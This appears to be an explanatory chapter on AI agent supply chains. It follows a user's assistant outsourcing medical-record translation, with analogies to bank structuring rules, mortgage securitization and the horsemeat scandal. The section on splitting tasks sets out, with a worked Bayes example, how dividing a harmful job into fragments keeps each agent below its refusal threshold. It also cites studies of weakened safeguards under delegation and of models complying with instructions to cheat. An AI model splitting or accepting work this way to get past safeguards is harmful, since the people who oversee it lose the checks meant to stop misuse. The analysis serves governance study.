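The operator protects Ana least in disputes, because it would be ruling on a complaint against a broker that pays it every day. An operator that had to pay refunds from its own money would choose its brokers more carefully. At a 15% commission, it would lose money on any broker that failed more than 15% of its customers, but only if those customers noticed the failure and asked for refunds.

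## Splitting a task so that no agent sees its purpose

Ana's assistant can prevent any one broker, translator or marketplace from seeing all of her mother's medical history by dividing the 400 pages among several companies. A single firm translating every page would have to read the whole history, however little else the assistant told it. But an agent that sees only part of a job may not know what the job is for, or notice that something is wrong with it.

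### What splitting protects and what it hides

Suppose the assistant replaces every name with a code and sends 80 pages to each of five translation firms. It restores the names when the pages come back, which also keeps their spelling consistent. One firm learns that somebody takes tablets for high blood pressure, and another that somebody once had an operation. Neither can easily tell who the patient is, or that both sets of pages are about the same woman. If one firm keeps its pages to train a model, it has only a fifth of the records.

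Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks needing little background are easier to divide this way and can go to less trusted agents, but that the best results often require the full context. For example, page 12 of the records might mention an allergy to penicillin, while page 310 prescribes it. A translator who read both pages might add a note. When the records are split among five firms, the two pages go to different translators, who can both translate perfectly without noticing the danger.

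Ana's assistant can look for such contradictions itself because it has all the pages. But if the broker's agent divides the job, perhaps nobody is paying it to look for allergies. Dividing a task so that someone can verify each part has the same side effect.

A loyal assistant also doesn't protect against an originating principal who means harm. The assistant may split the task itself, and the hired agents may then be the only ones with a reason to object.

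### How much one fragment shows

Suppose 1% of jobs have a harmful purpose, and each of five fragments is 2.7 times likelier to appear in a harmful job than in an innocent one. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × 2.7

for each fragment an agent sees. An estimate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If the fragments are independent, the estimate rises as follows.

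| Fragments seen | Odds that the purpose is harmful | Estimate | An agent that declines above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | Accepts |
| 1 | 2.7 to 99 | 2.7% | Accepts |
| 2 | 7.3 to 99 | 6.9% | Accepts |
| 3 | 19.7 to 99 | 16.6% | Declines |
| 4 | 53.1 to 99 | 34.9% | Declines |
| 5 | 143.5 to 99 | 59.2% | Declines |

Five agents that each see one fragment will complete a job that any of them would have declined after seeing all five fragments. None of them made a mistake, given what it knew, so replacing them with more careful reasoners wouldn't help.

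Suppose a task is split into five fragments, each of which appears independently in 81% of harmful jobs and 30% of innocent ones. Of 10,000 jobs, 100 are harmful. Any one fragment appears in 81 harmful jobs and 2,970 innocent ones, so an agent that sees only that fragment is right to think the job is probably innocent. All five appear together in about 35 harmful jobs and 24 innocent ones.

The rise to 59% depends on both assumptions. If the five fragments always appear together, in both harmful and innocent jobs, the last four add no information and the estimate stays at 2.7%. If only one job in 10,000 is harmful, five independent fragments raise the estimate to just 1.4%.

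The same calculation shows why splitting protects Ana's mother. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain illness, and each of five pages is 2.7 times as likely to come from a patient with the illness as from one without it. A firm with one page has little reason to suspect the illness, but a firm with all five would put the chance at 59%. If agents can pool their fragments to detect a harmful job, they can also pool them to work out what illness she has.

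### The zone of indifference

In 1938, the management theorist Chester Barnard described a *zone of indifference*, the range of orders that employees carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to the requests that an AI agent carries out without scrutiny because they break none of its rules. In the example above, the zone includes every job that the agent thinks is less than 10% likely to be harmful. Splitting can move a job into the zone without making it less harmful.

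Agents may also hesitate to object when they have doubts, since training makes them eager to please and to follow instructions. Tomašev and colleagues expect this reluctance whether the request comes from a person or another agent. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Ying, Yan and colleagues found that safeguards were weaker in four of six models when the work was divided among several agents.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous in its context, and then to question whoever sent it or ask a human. This could lead to many unnecessary questions. An agent that asked about every job with one suspicious fragment would ask about 3,051 of the 10,000 jobs, only 81 of which are harmful. The answers would also come from whoever divided the job, who may be hiding its purpose. Questions work better against honest mistakes. If a translator asks whether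 the patient has any allergies, Ana's assistant has good reason to check.

### Who is responsible when nobody saw the whole

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each official can say that her part was small or that she didn't know what the others were doing. Thompson argued that individuals can still be responsible, and that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have found out.

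Chains of agents make ignorance a more plausible excuse. The translation firm's owner may never see a page, and the firm's agent sees only what the broker's agent sends. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody can tell who is to blame, and they recommend strict roles with firm limits on what each agent may do. Strict roles make it easier to establish who did what, but an agent with a narrower role sees less of the job, so more agents can plausibly claim ignorance.

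People who label data for AI companies have worked for years without knowing what their tasks are for. The Intercept (2019) reported on Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. Google worked on the software and in 2017 sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, which divided such work into small tasks for people online. A Figure Eight account executive said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers stayed anonymous.

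Google's own employees learned what the project was for, and several resigned in protest. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. The Figure Eight executive said he knew of no discontent among his company's workers. This contrast suggests that knowing the purpose matters, but Google's engineers also had far more bargaining power than scattered contractors. Google had to answer for the project because its staff pressured it, rather than because it owed the labellers an explanation. People disagree about whether the project was wrong, but any labeller who would have refused the work never got the chance.

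When a task is split up, sometimes even the workers' managers don't know its purpose. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, concerns Appen, a company that sells language data and held American defence contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. One man living in a Kenyan refugee camp transcribed short Somali recordings for Appen that didn't follow on from one another. He and his friends discussed what the recordings might be for and couldn't work it out, so pooling fragments doesn't always reveal a purpose. A manager of Somali workers said he couldn't always find out either.

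In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) treats it as established that these workers served the military. The reporters who investigated were more cautious, because they couldn't connect particular tasks to particular contracts. That uncertainty is part of the problem, since people can't assign responsibility for a use they can't trace.

### Dividing payments to avoid a report

Banking law assigns responsibility more clearly. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could try to avoid the report by splitting a payment into smaller ones. The federal rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, therefore treats several payments as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day.

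In a 2003 ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting*, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) applied an earlier version of this rule to a case that closely resembles a divided task. A customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. FinCEN decided that the company had to file the report, and would have had to even if the customer had sent the money to two recipients instead of one.

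The person who divides the payments is separately responsible. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split a transaction, or help someone split one, to evade a reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

A similar rule for agents would hold the broker responsible if it knew about all the fragments, and would punish anyone who divided a job to hide a harmful purpose. The translation firms that each saw one innocent-looking fragment would not be liable. This seems fair, but it would be harder to apply than the rule for payments, because fragments of a purpose can't be added up the way two payments of $7,000 can. FinCEN could also treat the company and its agents as one institution, which would be harder to do with five translation firms that each have a different owner.

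Ana's assistant divides the records for a good reason, so the rule would have to depend on the purpose of splitting, which is hard to prove. A duty that depends on knowledge also gives brokers a reason to know less. A broker that deletes its job records every night could truthfully say it never saw the fragments together.

### Stated purposes and records

The Data Labellers Association, which represents data workers in Kenya, wants companies to disclose who the work is for and what its purpose is. Agents could receive the same information with each fragment. A translator given the note "medical records, for a doctor's use" might then ask about allergies.

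A stated purpose does little to stop a customer who lies. If people with harmful purposes describe innocent ones as convincingly as everyone else does, the statement doesn't help the agent tell them apart, though investigators can later use a written lie as evidence against the person who told it. A statement can also be true but too narrow to help. A former Figure Eight worker recalled instructions to draw boxes around a product so that machines could recognise it, with no mention of who wanted the data.

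Stating the purpose reduces privacy because all five translation firms learn that the pages belong to someone under a doctor's care. It can also hurt a business competitively. A company that orders parts of an unreleased product from several suppliers may not want them to know what it is building, especially if they also work for its rivals. A broad category such as "medical treatment" reveals less than a full explanation and probably prevents most of the same honest mistakes.

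The party that divides the task could also keep a record of every fragment, who received it and why. That party already knows the whole job, so the record would reveal nothing new to anyone unless an investigator asked for it. Brokers that delete everything would also no longer have an excuse. But the record is most useful after the harm has happened, and a dishonest broker can falsify it. Depositing a hash of the record with a third party at the start would expose later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

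The main privacy risk is that someone steals the file showing how the fragments fit together, which would undo the protection that splitting gave Ana's mother. Brokers may also fear that investigators will leak their supplier lists to competitors. Limiting access and setting a deletion date would reduce both risks. The date would have to be months away, since errors in a translation can take weeks to appear.

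### Warnings between providers

Records don't help if a customer divides the job herself among agents from five unconnected companies. Those companies would have to warn one another. Banks already do this under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing. In June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced updated guidance confirming that these institutions may also share suspicions of fraud, including signs such as several accounts with similar identifying details.

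McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) explains that banks may share personal data in real time, even about someone who isn't the recipient's customer. They don't have to tell the person concerned. Participation is voluntary, and other privacy laws still apply. Banks had hesitated to share information about fraud because they were unsure about confidentiality and what the law covered. An AI company that isn't a financial institution can't rely on Section 314(b)'s protection.

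In the example, warnings from three providers would be enough to raise the estimate to 16.6%, and their agents would decline the job. But the providers can combine their warnings only if they know that the fragments belong to the same job. They could learn this from a shared code for the job, but they could also use the code to reassemble the medical records of Ana's mother.

Providers also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a provider receives one warning by three routes and counts it as three warnings, its estimate rises to 16.6% instead of 2.7%, and it declines a job that is almost certainly innocent. Each warning would need its own number so that recipients could recognise duplicates.

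Even accurate counting would harm some innocent customers. Of the 59 jobs that contain all five fragments, 24 are innocent. When one provider declines such a job, the customer can go elsewhere, but a shared warning could exclude her from the whole market without her knowing why. The providers are also competitors, so they could use warnings to learn about each other's customers, or refuse to share warnings with a new company to keep it out of the market. A neutral body that receives the warnings, tells customers about refusals and hears appeals would limit these abuses, though telling customers about refusals would also alert those who mean harm.

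### Identity checks on customers

Providers could also check who their customers are. A single provider could then notice that five accounts belong to the same person and look at their fragments of the task together. But knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what she wants, and in a chain the customer is often another company, so a translation firm that checks its customer's identity would find the broker rather than Ana.

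Banks check who owns the companies they serve, which creates a lot of repeated work. Gayed (2026), in the investors' newsletter *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, reports that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year in the United States, and that FinCEN proposed in November to end repeat ownership checks when an existing business customer opens another account. Agents could similarly reuse one check for many jobs. But if every provider sees the same credential, they can use it to track a customer from one job to the next.

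Checks also favour large companies. A provider that spends €200,000 a year on the systems pays 20 cents per customer if it has a million customers and €200 if it has a thousand. The smaller provider's cost per customer equals the whole €200 that the broker keeps from Ana's job. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), American lawmakers who want lighter rules cite an estimate that the financial sector spends $59 billion a year complying with its reporting and checking duties.

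Exempting small jobs would reduce the cost, but it would give people a reason to split large jobs into small ones. The exemption would then need a rule for adding up the jobs, so providers would again have to link them to one customer. At least in the United States, the government is moving towards fewer checks on small sums. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that regulators dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000.

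For ordinary work such as Ana's, a broad statement of purpose and a record that her assistant keeps are probably enough. They would help with the penicillin mistake, and neither requires the translation firms to know who she is. Shared warnings and identity checks are easier to justify for the most serious harms, where refusing 24 innocent jobs to stop 35 harmful ones may be worthwhile. But those harms are probably much rarer than one job in a hundred, so providers would need far stronger evidence than five weak fragments before they warned anyone.

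## Whether agent markets differ in kind from ordinary outsourcing

Most of what can go wrong in Ana's chain could also go wrong with human translators. Brokers hid their suppliers and subcontractors did careless work long before AI agents existed, and people dealt with this through contracts, inspections, courts and reputations. The same remedies should mostly work for agent markets, once adapted, if those markets are ordinary outsourcing at higher speed. Agent markets differ in kind if they lack something the remedies depend on, which stricter contracts or more inspections won't replace.

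### Why firms buy from strangers

The case for continuity starts with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist even though prices can coordinate production without them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he argued that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer makes one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and settles the details later. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

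Coase expected firms to replace markets where buyers can't say in advance exactly what they will want, which is more common with services than with goods. Ana's unwritten wishes are an example. Her assistant can redirect its own sub-agents at any time, but a hired agent has to do only what the two agreed. By Coase's reasoning, the assistant should hire an outsider to translate the printed certificates but translate the difficult medical pages itself, using an outsider for those pages only for the review that the clinic requires.

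Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains that markets work well when the seller's equipment and skills are useful to any customer. Purchases become risky once a seller has invested in something that is worth much less elsewhere, because buyer and seller then depend on each other, and either can exploit the other when something unexpected happens. For example, by Thursday, the human who reads handwriting for the translation firm has learned to decipher one particular doctor. Nobody else could catch up by Friday, so the firm could demand more money. Software weakens this dependence, because another agent can start on the printed pages and finish within the hour. Williamson cites reviews that counted more than 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006 and found broad support for it.

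On this view, self-interested contractors are normal. Firms hire them when they are cheaper, even with the cost of supervision, and take the work back when they aren't. A bad agent market should therefore shrink by itself, but only if buyers notice the bad work, and Ana may never find out that a translator guessed.

### How agents change the cost of contracting

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply Coase's theory of the firm to AI agents. Software may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost, and they expect this to change what firms buy rather than make themselves.

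Suppose the translation firm needs someone to read twenty handwritten pages. Doing it in-house costs €30, and a specialist charges €20.

| | In-house | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | €30 + €5 to organise = €35 | €20 + €25 to find, contract with and check = €45 |
| With agents | €30 + €1 to organise = €31 | €20 + €2 to find, contract with and check = €22 |

With agents, the firm hires the specialist, which adds a link to Ana's chain. But Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside the firm. The telephone, for example, makes firms smaller only if it reduces the first cost by more than the second. AI may also remove the specialist's advantage. If the firm can rent the specialist's model and read the pages for €20, doing the work in-house costs €21 and hiring the specialist costs €22. We therefore can't predict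 from the theory whether agents will make chains longer or shorter.

The costs also depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that can do the work itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an agent it already trusts, or hire a stranger. They expect agents to lower the cost of contracting for routine work, but for critical work, checking an AI agent may cost so much that a human is cheaper overall. Ana's marriage certificate is probably routine, while her mother's prescriptions are not.

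Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that cheaper contracting will make everyone better off. Price differences between sellers mostly survived the internet, though many economists expected it to eliminate them. Sellers may respond to clever buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Agents can also overload a market, as when job applicants use AI to send far more applications than employers can read.

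### Mortgages that lenders could sell

American mortgages in the early 2000s passed through long chains of people. A broker found the borrower and a lender made the loan. The lender then sold it to a bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold shares in the pool to investors, a process called *securitization*. A lender that expected to sell a loan within weeks had less reason to ask whether the borrower could repay it.

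It is hard to test whether lenders did become careless, because the loans they sold may have differed from the ones they kept. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig used an industry rule of thumb that made loans to borrowers with a credit score of at least 620 easier to sell than loans to borrowers just below it. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, and if anything slightly safer. If lenders had screened both groups equally carefully, the two should have defaulted at about the same rate.

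Loans just above the cutoff defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below it. The difference appeared only where a lender's own enquiries mattered, such as when borrowers provided little proof of income. Lenders pass a borrower's credit score down the chain in a single field, without the loan officer's doubts about the borrower's story.

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014) disputed this explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. They argued that lenders had followed guidelines from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and adopted 620 as their own cutoff for how carefully to check applicants. If so, lenders did check less above the cutoff, but the jump in defaults doesn't prove that they did so because the loans were easy to sell.

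The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally requires companies that package loans to keep at least 5% of the risk, though regulators exempted most standard mortgages. It also requires lenders to make a reasonable effort to establish that a borrower can repay. If a lender didn't, the borrower can use this as a defence against foreclosure, even after someone else has bought the loan. A similar rule for Ana would give her a claim against whoever holds her mother's records, however many companies the records had passed through.

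### Horsemeat sold as beef

In January 2013, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland published DNA tests of 27 beef burger products. Ten contained horse DNA, and one burger, sold by the supermarket chain Tesco, contained 29% as much horse as beef. In February, the British food regulator reported that 11 of 18 Findus beef lasagnes contained at least 60% horse.

Findus had bought the lasagnes from Comigel, a French company with a factory in Luxembourg. Comigel had bought the meat from another French company, Spanghero, which had ordered it through traders in Cyprus and the Netherlands. The meat came from Romania, whose government said the slaughterhouses had sold it as horse. The label changed further along the chain, as Ana's words about reuse did, but here somebody changed it deliberately. In 2019, a court in Paris sentenced a Dutch trader to prison and also convicted a former Spanghero director.

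The companies had paperwork for the meat, but the Irish authority tested the meat itself and had no customers to lose. The European Commission then coordinated tests across the European Union, and 193 of 4,144 samples (4.7%) contained horse DNA. In a second round the following year, 16 of 2,622 samples (0.6%) did. The rate may have fallen partly because sellers knew that inspectors were now looking for horse. Britain created a food crime unit, and European authorities set up a network to share information about suspected fraud.

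Both cases support the argument for continuity, because chains made up entirely of people lost track of what the buyer wanted, and governments repaired much of the damage with familiar tools. Regulators can measure defaults and DNA, and they could similarly check a sample of translations for wrong doses, but they have no equally simple test for whether a firm trained a model on Ana's records.

### Speed, length and cheap contracts

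Trading software already acts faster than people can supervise it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. American regulators require brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. Agent markets could use similar controls, so speed alone makes them different from ordinary outsourcing only in degree. It would make them different in kind if most serious harm were complete before any automatic control could act. Copying Ana's records takes seconds and nobody can undo it, but someone with a fax machine could do the same harm.

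On present evidence, the length of agent chains is also only a difference of degree. At least four companies stood between the Romanian slaughterhouses and the supermarkets. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long agent chains usually are, and the losses from tiered pricing should discourage very long ones. The European investigators could reconstruct the meat's route because each company kept invoices, and agents can keep much better records than invoices. It would be new if chains changed so fast, or left so few records, that nobody could reconstruct them afterwards, because courts and insurers would then have nothing to work with.

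Software makes contracts cheap to sign but not necessarily cheap to enforce. If pursuing a claim costs €300, Ana may pursue one over an €850 job. If a broker splits that job into 400 contracts worth about €2 each, no single contract is worth a dispute. This problem is familiar, because small purchases have always been too small to sue over, and the law can hold the broker responsible for the whole job. Agent markets would differ in kind if most of the economy consisted of such contracts and nobody was responsible for the work as a whole.

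### Copies that fail together

A second human translator is useful as a reader because two translators usually make different mistakes. AI models' mistakes are more alike. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

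Suppose the translation agent misreads 5% of the difficult words in Ana's records, and an independent reviewer would miss 5% of those mistakes. One difficult word in 400 would then be wrong in the final text. If the reviewing agent has the same weaknesses as the translation agent and misses 60% of the mistakes, the rate is 3%, twelve times as high. Ana would have paid two companies for little more protection than one could give her.

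Ordinary outsourcing can also concentrate risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals on the same day because they used the same supplier. When agents share a model, a flaw in it can affect their judgment as well as their availability, so the agents that check the work may miss the errors other agents made. Unlike a crash, these errors may go unnoticed. But a developer that finds the flaw can correct it for thousands of firms at once, which isn't possible with errors caused by careless human workers.

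This remains a difference of degree as long as buyers can get an independent check, from a human or from a program that works differently. If AI drove human translators out of business, Ana couldn't buy a human check at any price and would lose the usual remedy of a second opinion. Clinics and courts could prevent this by continuing to pay for some human reviews, even when these seem to cost more than they are worth on an average job.

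### Workers without liability or conscience

Software can't be imprisoned and has no savings to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to work under a principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that the concept of agency stops being useful in exactly the cases where an AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

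The owner is still legally liable. Agents can't go to prison, but neither can companies, and contractors could become insolvent long before AI, so neither problem is new. But the court in Paris could also punish the people who made the decisions. If a translation firm's agent starts selling records because it has learned that this raises revenue, there may be no individual who decided to sell them. Legislators can fill this gap by making a named manager answerable for what the agent does, much as some countries do for workplace safety.

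An AI agent's lack of a conscience is harder to make up for. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, had people delegate tasks in which cheating earned money. When told to cheat outright, language models were far more likely than human agents to comply. Task-specific warnings reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models are now old, and developers can train newer ones to refuse more often, so the result doesn't show how current agents would behave.

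A conscience doesn't guarantee good conduct either. The lenders and meat traders were people who risked their own money and liberty, and some still cheated. A model that always flags a suspicious dose could be more dependable than a tired translator.

The theory of outsourcing assumes more goodwill than it may seem to. Williamson thinks that most people do what they say most of the time, and that some do more, without calculating whether they will benefit. Contracts with human workers can be short partly for this reason, but an agent's owner can calculate whether each extra check is worthwhile.

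An owner may also be able to remove an agent's reluctance by changing its instructions, retraining it or switching to a more compliant model. A dishonest employer of humans has to find enough unscrupulous staff and keep them quiet. If owners can get full compliance from agents on demand, agent markets differ in kind from human ones in this respect. The difference is much smaller if developers build in refusals that owners can't switch off, though it then depends on what a few developers decide their models should refuse.

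### Fewer people who can object

People inside a company often expose its wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about one in six, more than the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did.

Suppose twenty people handle a job, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting something wrong. The chance that at least one does is 33%. If agents that don't report wrongdoing replace all but two of them, it falls to 4%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the figures would differ, but the chance would still clearly fall. Agents could report wrongdoing too, if their developers allowed it and somebody listened, but an owner has an obvious reason to prefer agents that don't.

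Outsiders would still catch some of what employees no longer report, as the Irish food inspectors did without an informant. But inspectors have to know what to test for, and Google's own staff were the ones who objected to Project Maven. Automation has long been reducing the number of people in factories and offices, so having fewer of them is a difference of degree. A chain in which nobody is in a position to refuse would be a difference in kind, because the work could continue without any person's consent.

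### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, but also without anyone intending it, because companies and governments need people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

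Workers in the United States receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who sometimes refuse to obey.

If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to faster competitors, and a country that does so falls behind its rivals. Each AI system can follow its instructions correctly while society drifts away from what people want. Ana's chain is a small example, since every agent in it can serve its own principal faithfully while the result suits her badly.

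Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution can't easily rescue another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, but it would no longer depend on their work or taxes. In a mild version, people are richer than today but have little say over where the economy goes. In a severe one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

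The main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to listen less to its citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this evidence in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Pensioners are another possible counterexample, because politicians pay close attention to them even though the economy doesn't need their work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show how a government would treat a whole population it didn't need.

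*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. But a gradual loss of influence leaves people time to intervene. Voters who lose their jobs, for example, might vote to restrict AI long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion in the meantime. They agree that people can still intervene, but say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan. The argument is therefore better read as a warning about incentives than as a forecast with known odds.

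### Whether loyal assistants preserve human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest "AI delegates" that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition. Ana's assistant is such a delegate, but it may not be able to preserve her influence if nearly every other agent in the economy works for a firm.

There is a good case that an AI assistant would strengthen a consumer's position. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who deal in homes every day. An assistant that draws on millions of earlier purchases could give her the bargaining power of a frequent buyer. It could also start negotiating much earlier than she would, for example in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

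Assistants could also strengthen people's position in disputes. In 2019, thousands of couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash filed separate claims about their pay. DoorDash's contracts required individual arbitration, a private alternative to court, for which the company owed a fee of about $1,900 per case. DoorDash resisted, but in February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate about 5,000 of the claims, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees alone. Lawyers organised that campaign, but assistants could make such campaigns routine. If forty customers of the same translation firm each have an €850 claim, their assistants could find one another and bring a joint case worth €34,000, which a lawyer might be willing to take.

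The firms would adapt, though. DoorDash had already asked its couriers to accept new terms with a different arbitration body, whose rules let a few test cases go first. Firms will also have their own agents. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer's share of the profit fell slightly when both sides upgraded to the stronger model. And if filing a claim costs nothing, courts may be flooded with claims, as employers have been with job applications, and respond with higher fees or longer queues that hurt people with real grievances.

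More fundamentally, a buyer's power depends on having money. Suppose an assistant saves a household 10% on everything it buys. If the household spends €3,000 a month, it gains €300. If its members lose half their income because firms no longer need their work, the assistant saves them €150 and they are still €1,350 worse off. Cheaper goods from AI-run firms or a public income could make up for some of this loss, but a loyal assistant can provide neither.

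Litigation has a similar limit, since an assistant can enforce Ana's existing rights but can't stop a legislature from weakening them. It also can't give her back the influence that comes from being needed. A translator who refuses to hand medical records to an insurer can delay the work, at least until the firm finds someone else. An assistant can only take Ana's business elsewhere, and if every firm uses the same kind of agents, it may not find a better one.

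Assistants might replace some of that influence if they acted together. A broker can ignore Ana's demand for "no reuse", but it would have trouble ignoring it from two million customers whose assistants all refused to sign without it. People rarely organise like this now because it takes too much effort, but software could do most of it. Competition law might treat some of these agreements as illegal buyers' cartels, especially if they covered prices. The companies that supply the assistants would also control how they coordinated, so customers would have to make sure that they kept this power themselves.
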